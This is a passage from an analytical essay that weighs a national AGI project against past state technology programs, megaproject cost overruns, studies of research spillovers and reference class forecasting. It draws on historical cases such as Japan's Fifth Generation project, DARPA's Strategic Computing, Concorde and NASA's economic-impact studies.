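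It reached that speed, which the computer scientist David Warren called "an outstanding accomplishment" in his evaluation for the project's final conference in 1992 (Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*). ICOT also wrote an operating system and many applications in its own logic language. According to Uchida (1994, in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*), one program solved open problems in a branch of algebra, and another predicted possible judgments in criminal cases.

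But a MITI committee concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell products based on them within a few years. One obstacle was that the major software ran only on ICOT's own machines. Warren had warned that ordinary commercial computers would soon overtake specialized ones, and Uchida's figures show how quickly they did. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of its language for standard workstations, and one commercial processor ran it at 3.7 million inferences a second. If the tests were comparable and the work could be divided without loss, about 27 of those processors would have matched the 100 million target, for which ICOT had built machines with about 1,000 processors.

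Most of the foreign experts who evaluated the project praised it, but they were hardly neutral. Shapiro (1992), one of the evaluators, described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by logic-programming researchers against the two MITI officials in the room. The researchers wanted MITI to keep ICOT open. The experts' concessions are therefore more informative than their praise. Shapiro thought ICOT had shown that its approach was practical but not that it was better than others. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero".

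Bibel defends the project by arguing that basic research should be compared with what would have happened without it. He credits it with training hundreds of young researchers, connecting Japanese computer scientists with colleagues abroad and prompting other governments to fund similar work. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts only about 100 young engineers. Uchida's staffing figures may explain the difference, since ICOT had 90 members in 1991 and another 500 people worked on the project at companies. About 30 of the researchers moved to major universities. These benefits are real, but MITI could probably have trained the same people without building custom computers.

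### Alvey, Britain's response

Britain's program took its name from a committee that reported in 1982. The government told Parliament in 1983 that the industry had asked for the committee because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard (1983)). The program funded joint research by companies and universities on software engineering, chips, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, examined why a government that advocated staying out of the market had invested in one of the country's fastest-growing industries.

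Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey for most of its life, later argued that supporting research was not enough to build a high-technology industry (Oakley, in *Look Back in Alvey*). He still thought Alvey had created a pool of skilled people and improved cooperation between companies and universities. But Alvey had promised competitiveness, and in 1990 ICL's parent company sold 80 percent of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker, to Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation. A five-year research program could do little about ICL's size or finances, so it is hard to blame Alvey for the sale.

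### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, ran the American program. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace it to two men with different ideas of how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, pictured a pyramid in which better chips would make better computers possible, those computers would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. He expected research to be unpredictable and resisted detailed plans. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed support from Congress and the armed forces, so he promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, a computerized assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-planning software for the Navy, all by set dates.

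The promised applications depended on computer vision and on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that it could adapt to any task, but researchers could not combine the necessary abilities in one system. Computer vision never interpreted camera images reliably enough for the vehicle. DARPA canceled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Speech recognition and language understanding had looked less promising but did better. By 1989 a speech system could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, and programs that understood written language also met their goals.

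DARPA's managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work. Around 1990 they gave up on machine intelligence and redirected the effort toward faster computers for scientific calculation. The program had more success there and helped show that machines with many processors could do useful work, but the market for them was small. Thinking Machines, the best-known company that DARPA supported, sold about 90 percent of its computers to federal agencies or defense contractors and later went bankrupt.

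Roland and Shiman explain the failure by comparing Strategic Computing with Apollo. NASA could plan how the spacecraft's parts would connect because the parts existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing tried to plan how inventions would fit together before anyone had made them. This is a persuasive explanation of the canceled applications. It also suggests that Apollo can't teach planners how to run a program that depends on breakthroughs, because Low's group at NASA had believed that a Moon landing required none.

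Defenders of the program point to MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs made, and to a logistics program that helped the Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people claimed that the logistics program alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during those years, a claim Roland and Shiman repeat without testing. John Alic argues in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, that it would be misleading to call the program a failure because its goals were so varied and there were few ways to measure success. Those reasons would make it equally hard to call the program a success.

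DARPA never published a full assessment. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but an office director later withdrew the funding, reasoning that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. Congress didn't ask for an accounting either. If other agencies make the same calculation, the public record of state programs will contain too few failures even before advocates choose which cases to cite.

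### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project would collect brain data, simulate the brain on supercomputers and use the results in medicine and computing.

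In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project. The project's leaders had just dropped research on cognition from its core, and the signatories thought the remaining program was too narrow and badly governed. They asked for an independent review and said they would boycott the project if the Commission ignored their concerns. Many also doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to simulate it usefully. Mediators largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and turned toward shared tools and data.

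The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulation of the whole human brain. Its researchers had published thousands of papers, mapped the brain in great detail and built models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations. Supporters at the time valued the maps and the shared infrastructure, while critics thought the project's many separate pieces of work had not added up to a better understanding of the brain.

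Unlike the programs of the 1980s, the Human Brain Project appears in arguments for a European AI project. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) suggests that it and CERN could serve as models for collaboration on a similar scale. The project showed that the EU could keep more than a hundred institutions working together for a decade, but it also committed them to one scientist's approach before his colleagues had accepted it.

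### A program with a known target

The US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project had the much clearer goal of producing scientific software for exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 calculations a second. The project developed the software and paid companies for research on components, while the department's laboratories bought the computers under separate contracts for roughly $500 million to $600 million each.

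In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass the exascale threshold in the public ranking of supercomputers. Aurora, in Illinois, and El Capitan, in California, followed in 2024. All three were later than officials had once hoped. Aurora was originally a smaller machine due in 2018, but Intel dropped the chip planned for it. The Department of Energy could absorb the delay because it had also ordered machines built with chips from Intel's competitor AMD.

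Whether Japan's Fugaku supercomputer counts as an exascale computer depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Fugaku Update* (Matsuoka, 2021) gives its peak speed as 488 petaflops, or about half an exaflop, in the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. Its peak is 1.95 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but often good enough for training AI.

The Exascale project succeeded, but the companies involved already sold fast processors, and the main task was to connect thousands of them efficiently. Governments have also become less inclined to design everything themselves. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer runs on a processor that Fujitsu developed for it with RIKEN, the national research institute, but for its successor, due in 2030, RIKEN (2025) plans to combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia's graphics chips.

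### Why the programs disappointed

| Program | Wrong technical approach? | Goal too vague to test? | Overtaken by commercial hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Largely | Partly: the speed target was clear | Yes |
| Strategic Computing | Yes, for expert systems | Yes, for machine intelligence | Partly |
| Alvey | It backed several | Yes | Not a main cause |
| Human Brain Project | Disputed | Yes | No |
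| Exascale | No | No | No, it used commercial chips |

A government can avoid the hardware problem fairly easily by buying chips from the companies that make the best ones. A vague goal is harder to avoid in a program to build AGI. Officials could name tests in advance, but they would be tempted to change them if the system did badly, much as DARPA changed its goal. Choosing the wrong approach does the most damage, because a well-managed program can meet all its targets and still produce something nobody needs. ICOT worked in three stages and set each stage's budget according to the results of the one before (*R&D History of the FGCS Project*). These reviews could show whether researchers were making progress with logic programming, but not whether they should be using a different approach.

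### What has changed since

Much of what these programs failed to deliver now exists, so their failures do not show that AGI is impossible. By 2026 AI systems could translate between most major languages, hold spoken conversations, write working software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities. Private companies built nearly all of these systems. Berg and Ho's estimate of around $230 billion a year for American AI hardware is more than a hundred times what the three programs of the 1980s spent in total, or dozens of times more after adjusting for inflation.

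Most of these systems use neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by people. Roland and Shiman describe a "new connectionism", modeled on the links between brain cells, that influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s and then lost favor. In 1989 a small neural network learned to steer NavLab, a research van at Carnegie Mellon University that the program had supported. DARPA could not have built today's AI by backing neural networks more heavily, since the computing power and data did not exist. But the program's experience shows that even well-informed officials had difficulty telling which line of research would matter.

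The old programs are therefore mainly evidence about whether a state can pick the right route to a machine nobody has built. A national AGI project would start with an advantage they lacked, because companies have already found a method that keeps producing better systems. If larger versions of today's models are enough to reach AGI, a government would mostly need chips, electricity and skilled people, and the task would be more like exascale computing. If AGI requires new ideas, the project would be closer to Strategic Computing, and pooling the country's chips in one organization would make a wrong choice more damaging. Researchers disagree about which is true. The Genesis Mission depends less on the answer, because it gives scientists computing power and data for many different problems.

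DARPA eventually got its driverless vehicle by offering a prize for crossing a desert course and leaving the choice of method to the competitors. According to Scientific American, none of the 15 vehicles in the first race finished. The next year four completed a 132-mile route within the ten-hour limit, and the winner, from Stanford University, ran its software on six computers with Intel laptop processors. DARPA only had to define the finish line and pay the winner $2 million. A prize of that size would add little to the race for AGI, where companies already have far larger incentives. It would also be much harder to define what counts as achieving AGI.

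## Prestige projects and their claimed spillovers

Defenders of a project that cost too much or found too few customers often argue that it shouldn't be judged against its plan. Some cite the prestige it brought, and others cite spillovers, which are benefits to people or industries outside the project's own goal. Strategic Computing's defenders, for example, cited its chip-making service for universities. Either claim can be true, but both are hard to check because sponsors seldom say in advance how much prestige or spillover they expect.

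### The attractions of very large projects

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014), Flyvbjerg lists four attractions of megaprojects, which he calls "sublimes":

- The technological sublime is the excitement engineers get from building the longest, tallest or fastest thing.
- The political sublime is the pleasure politicians take in monuments and the publicity they bring.
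- The economic sublime is the money and jobs that go to companies, unions, consultants and lawyers.
- The aesthetic sublime is the pleasure people take in something very large and beautiful.

Contractors get paid and politicians make announcements years before anyone knows whether a project works, which helps explain why projects with poor prospects still find supporters. But Flyvbjerg does not measure the sublimes, and one could find most of them in almost any large project, including successful ones, so they are a reason to check a sponsor's case carefully but don't show that it is wrong.

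Prestige can also be a project's stated purpose. Kennedy promised an impressive Moon landing, and Apollo delivered it. Claims of prestige deserve more suspicion when they appear only after the plan has failed. Some planners have asked whether Australians really regret the Sydney Opera House, despite its enormous overrun. Flyvbjerg answers that the controversy ended the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, and that the loss includes the great buildings he never designed. Nobody can verify that loss, but Flyvbjerg also points out that the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao is famous too, and its builders finished it on time and on budget.

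### Concorde and its American rival

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to develop Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for an estimated £150 million to £170 million. The estimate rose to about £500 million in 1966 and passed £1 billion in 1973. Flyvbjerg lists Concorde's cost overrun as 1,100 percent. That figure probably includes inflation, because the same list gives 1,300 percent for the 1976 Montreal Olympics, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) puts Montreal at 1,266 percent before correcting for inflation and 720 percent after.

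Airlines held options on more than 70 Concordes, but most gave them up in 1973. The manufacturers built 20, including test aircraft, and only British Airways and Air France flew them commercially. The two airlines bought nine and later took over five unsold ones for nominal sums. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which left few profitable routes.

British ministers had hoped that building Concorde with France would help their country join the European Economic Community, but President de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application less than two months after the Concorde treaty was signed. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the project, but the treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would sue. Concorde flew safely for many years and became a source of national pride, but few of the taxpayers who funded it could afford to fly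 on it.

Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but abandoned it because it was too heavy. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype. Supporters had warned that the United States would lose its lead in airliners if it quit. In this one case, the country kept the market after giving up the prestige project, and Boeing sold its slower 747 for decades.

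### The Olympic Games

Budzier and Flyvbjerg have usable cost figures for 23 Olympic Games since 1968, and all 23 went over budget. The average overrun was 159 percent after inflation and the median 118 percent, not counting roads, railways and airports. The figures include Paris 2024, whose costs were still partly estimates.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | On budget or below | More than 50% over |
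|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Defense | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |

Defense projects resemble IT projects, in that about half keep to their budgets and a minority overrun badly. Aerospace projects nearly always go over.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg blame the Olympics' cost overruns partly on the fixed opening date. The sports federations and the International Olympic Committee also decide what the Games must include, while the host guarantees to cover any extra cost. When something goes wrong, the organizers can't delay or build less, so they spend more.

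Early figures for cost overruns can be misleading. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* put the overrun for that year's Games in Rio de Janeiro at 51 percent, while the 2024 edition puts it at 352 percent. The two editions imply different original budgets, about $3.1 billion and $5.2 billion. Inflation explains only part of that difference, so the two budgets probably cover different items.

Evidence on whether hosts gain economically is mixed. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite research that found persistent losses on such events, and other work showing that the benefits are often smaller than expected because the visitors and spending displace other visitors and spending. They also cite a 2021 study by Firgo, which compared host regions with regions that had bid and lost, and found that the Summer Games raised regional income per person but the Winter Games did not. Losing bidders are a sensible comparison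 because they also wanted the Games, but a host region's gain may partly be business drawn from elsewhere in the same country.

### What would have happened otherwise

The same problem arises with spillovers from research. Suppose a program costs $10 billion and produces side inventions worth $6 billion to other industries. Suppose also that without the program, 80 percent of its engineers and money would have gone into other research, which produces 50 cents of spillovers per dollar. That research would have produced $4 billion of spillovers (0.8 × 10 × 0.5), so the program added $2 billion, not $6 billion. Economists call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual, and a list of a program's useful inventions omits it.

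### A large return on NASA's research

NASA hired the forecasting company Chase Econometrics in the 1970s to estimate how its research affected the economy. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, calculated how much American productivity grew each year from 1960 to 1974 beyond what more workers and equipment could explain. He then used regression to relate this growth to NASA's research spending, other research spending, the mix of industries and how close the economy was to full capacity. The effect of research began after two years, peaked in the fifth and ended after the seventh.

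Evans estimated that NASA research returned 43 percent a year. He also forecast that spending an extra $1 billion on it every year from 1975 would make national output $23 billion higher in 1984. *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (Pike, 1995) describes how supporters turned this into a return of $23 for every dollar. They misread the forecast, because NASA would have spent an extra $10 billion by 1984. Hertzfeld's *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment* gives the cumulative gain as $83 billion, or about $8 for every extra dollar spent.

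Even the smaller ratio rests on weak evidence. Evans's equation implies that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research, which is hard to believe. According to Hertzfeld, Chase tried about 60 versions of the equation on 15 years of data and chose the one that looked best. If NASA's research had no effect, a test with a 5 percent error rate would find an effect in about three of 60 independent attempts. The versions weren't independent, but the risk of a false positive was clearly high.

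*NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that Chase "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were so large. In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with more years of data and corrected variables, and this time the effect was not statistically different from zero. Hertzfeld adds that this doesn't mean NASA's research brought no return. Its budget was about a quarter of 1 percent of the economy, less than the margin of error in measuring total output.

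Another popular figure, a return of $7 per dollar, came from a 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute. The study estimated the return on all American research and assumed that NASA's was average, so it provided no separate evidence about NASA.

Pike preferred a study that traced individual products. In 1989 consultants working for NASA counted $21 billion in sales and savings from technologies that the agency had publicized between 1978 and 1986. Only about $5 billion came from products or companies that would not have existed without NASA. Pike compared that $5 billion with a budget of more than $54 billion and called it a return of ten cents on the dollar. The comparison is partly unfair because most of that budget paid for space missions, which had value of their own, but it reasonably answers the claim that the spillovers alone repaid the cost.

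### Moon-race spending, county by county

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, compared places instead of years. NASA chose contractors that were already good at the work, so their later growth might have happened anyway. To avoid relying on NASA's choices, they used declassified CIA reports to identify Soviet space technologies, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. The patents showed which industries in which counties had the right skills before the Moon race began. The study then followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

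The favored industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others. But Kantor and Whalley found no spillover to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and little sign that the contractors became more productive. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, reports that each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for typical government spending.

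The size of that effect is uncertain. The working-paper version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2023) estimated $1.60 per dollar, more than five times the later estimate. But NASA's spending did no better than ordinary government spending in either version.

Local estimates can overstate or understate the national effect. If engineers move to a county with a NASA contract, the county gains what other places lose. If its residents spend their new income on goods from another state, the local figure understates the national gain, as the Cato Institute has explained. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors did move toward the space industries, but their model suggested that such effects were too small to make the local and national results differ much.

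A comparison between counties also can't detect a benefit that reaches all of them equally. Apollo's guidance computer program was one of the biggest early buyers of integrated circuits, and if its orders made chips cheaper, they did so for everyone. Kantor and Whalley say their estimates of technological spillovers are probably too low, because they leave out universities, NASA's own centers, other countries and sectors other than manufacturing. So the study is good evidence against a local boom and weaker evidence against a national one.

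### Wartime research contracts

The best evidence for large spillovers comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on subjects including radar, penicillin and electronics. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all of these contracts and followed patents by county and type of technology. Before the war, patenting had grown at the same rate in the areas that would get the most funding as in the others. By 1970, those areas were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than areas that got none.

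Later federal money helped, but neither it nor the original contractors accounted for the growth. New companies had moved in or started up nearby, and employment in related industries had risen. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting in the funded technologies grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain and not just a shift between counties. War damage abroad may explain part of the difference.

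The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for early research on uranium, but the Army ran the bomb program, which cost about three times as much as the office's contracts. Findings about those contracts are therefore not evidence about the Manhattan Project.

Kantor has suggested that Apollo produced few spillovers because it combined existing ideas instead of advancing basic science. That may be part of the answer, but Gross and Sampat describe the wartime contracts as applied research too. Those contracts covered many fields, went to many laboratories and came when Washington paid for very little research outside agriculture. Apollo had one goal, and by then the government was already funding a great deal of related military work. Two episodes are too few to determine which difference mattered most.

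### Putting a price on CERN

In a 2016 cost-benefit analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the economist Massimo Florio and two colleagues estimated a probability of around 90 percent that its benefits through 2025 would exceed its costs, with an expected net benefit of about €2.9 billion. Roughly a third of the benefits came from the higher lifetime earnings of students who trained there, and another third from technology that helped suppliers and other users. They left out future uses of the physics, which they considered unpredictable.

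The earnings figure depends on how much less those students would have earned without CERN, and people able to join a leading physics laboratory would probably have done well elsewhere. Small changes in that assumption could remove much of the surplus. CERN's most famous spillover, the World Wide Web, began there in 1989, before the collider existed. The Web shows that a laboratory can produce something far more valuable than its planned output, but one example can't establish how often this happens.

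### Missions as industrial policy

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments create new industries by setting ambitious missions, and she uses Apollo as a model. According to Kantor and Whalley, she holds that NASA coordinated research unusually well and that rivalry with the Soviet Union made scientists work harder. She also points out that public money paid for early work on the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies in the iPhone.

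Mariana Mazzucato's critics, including the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, say she credits the state with value that companies created by testing products on customers. Her iPhone example also has survivorship bias, because it starts with a successful product and works backward to the public research behind it. A fair test would start with all the research the government funded. Kantor and Whalley report that, in a survey of space scientists soon after the Moon race, most of the advances credited to NASA were incremental.

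Mazzucato acknowledges that public investments can fail. The US Department of Energy lost about $500 million on the solar company Solyndra and lent a similar amount to Tesla, which repaid its loan early. She argues that the government should have taken a share in Tesla, so that gains from its successful investments could cover losses on the failed ones. Her argument is sensible, but it supports making many separate investments rather than funding one giant project.

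The wartime contracts support her claim that governments can steer innovation, but Kantor and Whalley's results count against her favorite example. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley advises asking how much completing the mission is worth.

### Spillovers from a state AI project

To produce a net gain in spillovers, a national AGI project would have to outdo a much stronger alternative than the wartime contracts did. Private companies already employ most of the leading AI researchers and buy most of the chips, so a state project would take many of its people and machines from work that was already producing spillovers.

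AI may transform the rest of the economy, but the project should be credited only with the difference it made. Suppose AI of a certain ability would add $500 billion a year to national income, and the project brought it forward by a year, about the speedup that Berg and Ho expect from pooling the country's chips. The project's contribution would be about $500 billion once, not every year afterward. If companies would have reached that ability just as soon without the project, it would have contributed nothing. New data centers would bring local construction work, but Kantor and Whalley's results give reason to doubt that the benefits would spread much beyond the contractors.

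The case for the project would be stronger if it did work that companies have little reason to do or share, such as publishing scientific data, testing whether models are safe or giving universities computing time. That would look more like the wartime contracts than like Apollo. Secrecy would be an obstacle, since a government racing a rival would not want to publish its methods or let its staff leave for private companies. The wartime research was secret too, but the government released much of it soon after the victory. It is much less clear when a race to AGI would end.

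## Which projects a national AGI project should be compared with

Premise 3 of the argument for a crash program was that an AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project and Apollo in the ways that mattered to their success. Testing it requires a way to decide which past projects a new one resembles. Planners do this in reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost, time or chance of success from the outcomes of similar projects.

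### How reference class forecasting works

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the spread of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the spread to find its most likely outcome.

Suppose engineers price a railway at $1 billion, and the final costs of ten earlier railways differed from their estimates by −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 150 percent. Half of them cost at most 25 percent more than estimated, so a budget of $1.25 billion gives an even chance of having enough. Eight of the ten cost at most 60 percent more, so $1.6 billion gives about an 80 percent chance. Ten projects would be too few in practice, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), written for an investigation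 into a late and expensive tram line, recommends at least 20 to 30.

In the third step, planners can easily bring their optimism back in by insisting that their project is better than average. One safeguard is to move their guess most of the way back toward the class average:

forecast = m + r × (g − m)

Here m is the average overrun in the class, g is the planners' guess, and r measures how well past guesses have matched outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the average is 40 percent, the planners guess 10 percent, and r is 0.3, the forecast is 31 percent. The tram report allows adjustments only when objective evidence supports them.

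The reference class also has to include failures. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) requires this because a planner who sees both successes and failures has to consider the whole range of outcomes. An advocate who cites only the Manhattan Project and Apollo has a reference class of two successes.

### The record in British transport

The British Treasury began requiring empirical adjustments for optimism in 2003, and the Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting the next year. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes this forecasting method as established.

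*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the change with 68 American ones whose planners had not used the method. The average British overrun was 5 percent, compared with 38 percent in an earlier Treasury study. British planners aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of their projects did. American planners aimed for a 70 percent chance, and 53 percent of their projects stayed within budget.

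The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks. The earlier figure comes from a study of 50 public projects of many kinds, and the records needed to recalculate it no longer exist. Park counted only finished projects and measured overruns only from the completed design, by which point much of the usual cost increase has happened. The comparison with the United States is fairer, but for roads alone the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. As with James Webb's margin for Apollo, a bigger budget can also reduce an overrun without making the project cheaper. Park notes a fear that builders may spend more, since budgeted money tends to get used.

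Britain's High Speed 2 railway shows how reference class forecasting can fail. In May 2026 the transport secretary told Parliament that finishing the line would cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. The previous government had budgeted £35 billion to £45 billion in 2019 prices, so inflation may account for part of the gap. Budzier (2026), who heads the firm that supplied the reference class forecast, argues in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* that the percentage added for risk could not make up for a starting estimate that was far too low. He has an interest in defending his firm's work, and according to an official review the percentages were too low as well. But his point about the starting estimate is arithmetically sound, and it is a serious problem for AGI. Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing and research AGI would take, so forecasters have no number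 to add a margin to.

### One project in many classes

The method also depends on choosing the right class. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and an outcome may be more common in some than in others. An insurer would predict very different lifespans for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons depending on whether it used the figures for smokers or for marathon runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

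A national AGI project is also hard to classify. It would be an urgent state program, a large software project, an enormous construction job and research toward something nobody has built, and it would probably absorb private laboratories. Advocates and opponents can therefore each compare it with the class of projects whose record best supports their case.

### Urgent programs for weapons and vaccines

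Supporters of a national AGI project could also point to successes other than the Manhattan Project and Apollo, such as Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. The Navy got permission to develop it in December 1956 and sped up the work after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. The first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960, years ahead of the original plan. The first missiles had a range of about 1,200 nautical miles, short of the 1,500 the Navy wanted, but they worked well enough to deter an attack.

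Other agencies rushed to copy the charts the Navy used to track thousands of tasks in its Polaris missile program. In his 1972 history of the program, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that the charts contributed little to the missile and mainly impressed outsiders, who then left the program alone.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. It backed six main candidates and paid for production before anyone knew which would work, much as the Army had paid for both uranium and plutonium. American regulators authorized two of the six in December 2020 and two more later. Companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January, about a fifth of the target. The program was still a great success, because new vaccines usually take many years to develop.

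Both programs started from well-developed science. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna had begun testing its vaccine in people two months before the government announced Warp Speed. The program to develop an AIDS vaccine lacked that advantage and did much worse. In May 1997 President Clinton recalled Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing and set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years, but scientists still don't have one.

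The best count for weapons projects comes from the list of nuclear programs, where 10 of 16 dedicated projects with a known outcome produced a bomb. Nobody has made a comparable list for urgent vaccine programs.

### The war on cancer

President Nixon's cancer program belongs to a different class of project, research toward a goal that no one had shown to be achievable. In a newspaper advertisement in December 1969, campaigners told Nixon that he could cure cancer and asked why the country shouldn't do it by its 200th birthday in 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort at that stage to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

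He was largely right. In 1976, the year campaigners had hoped for a cure, researchers in San Francisco reported that a cancer-causing gene carried by a virus had come from a normal gene in animal cells. This helped show that cancer can arise from damage to a cell's own genes, one of the basic ideas needed for the work. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. The money was not wasted, because the program paid for much of the research behind later treatments.

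### Taking over existing firms

The Manhattan Project had no atomic-bomb companies to absorb, but a national AGI project would face several competing laboratories. The government may not need to buy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. The government could use the Act to take so many chips that nobody else could train the most advanced models. The paper adds that experts dispute how far these powers would reach without approval from Congress or the courts.

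Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a response to the US-China commission's 2024 proposal, asked whether the top companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could stay. The commission's report answered none of these questions. The priority rating the commission proposed would not let the government seize companies.

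In 2011 Clayton Christensen and colleagues wrote in Harvard Business Review that 70 to 90 percent of mergers fail. That figure is a weak base rate for the failure of an AI project, because a merger can disappoint its buyers and still leave a working company. Google combined its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and continued to produce leading models, but it already owned both, so the case differs from a merger between companies.

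Government takeovers are rarer. In December 1917 the United States took control of its competing railroads because wartime traffic had jammed them. The government pooled their cars and routes, and freight moved more easily, but it had lost roughly $1 billion by the time it returned the railroads to their owners in 1920. Pooling AI laboratories' chips would be similar, except that the railroads already knew how to run trains, while the laboratories would be trying to invent something during the merger.

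### What each class predicts

| Reference class | Base rate it supports | What it can help predict |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent state weapons or vaccine programs | 63% of dedicated nuclear projects built a bomb, or 32% of states that explored one; no count for vaccines | Whether the project reaches its goal |
| Large IT projects | Average overrun 73%; 18% of projects overran by half or more, and by 447% on average | Cost of software and integration |
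| Data centers and power supply | Average overruns of 1% to 16% for solar, wind, transmission and fossil-fuel plants; 120% for nuclear plants | Cost and schedule of the hardware |
| Research toward an unproven goal | No reliable rate; the war on cancer missed its early goal, and the computing programs of the 1980s mostly disappointed | Whether the project reaches its goal |
| Takeover or merger of firms | 70–90% fail by one loose estimate | Disruption to working laboratories |

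Much of the disagreement comes from using one class of projects to answer a question better answered by another, such as treating overruns as evidence that a project won't reach its goal.

The budget for a national AGI project can depend heavily on the class of projects it is compared with. Suppose a government budgets $100 billion and treats the project as an IT project. The worst 18 percent of IT projects overrun by an average of 447 percent, which adds about 80 percentage points to the expected overrun (0.18 × 447) and would alone justify an $80 billion reserve. The typical IT project would need no reserve, but the average project in the worst 18 percent would cost about $547 billion.

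The IT data come mostly from projects far smaller than a national AGI project, and average overruns are much smaller in construction. Berg and Ho estimate that generating enough power for one very large training site would cost about $8 billion with gas turbines. With the average overrun for fossil-fuel plants, the cost would rise to about $9.3 billion. If the site used new nuclear reactors instead, the expected overrun would be much larger, because nuclear plants cost more than twice their original estimates on average.

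### Whether the route is known

The choice of projects to compare with an AGI project depends most on whether anyone knows how to reach the goal. Levin and Maas call the period when this becomes true a "runway", meaning that the main theoretical breakthroughs have already happened and engineers can finish the work quickly if someone pays for it.

Levin and Maas describe a problem as on the "runway" when a large effort could greatly speed up its solution. This depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on it at the same time. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody could have divided the work into solvable tasks. By 1942 scientists could do that. Operation Warp Speed was also on its runway, but the war on cancer was not. Levin and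 Maas think DARPA's Strategic Computing program also started too early.

For AGI they describe three possibilities:

- The runway lies ahead, because researchers still need basic discoveries. They thought this most likely in 2020.
- The field is already on it, because making current models much larger will be enough.
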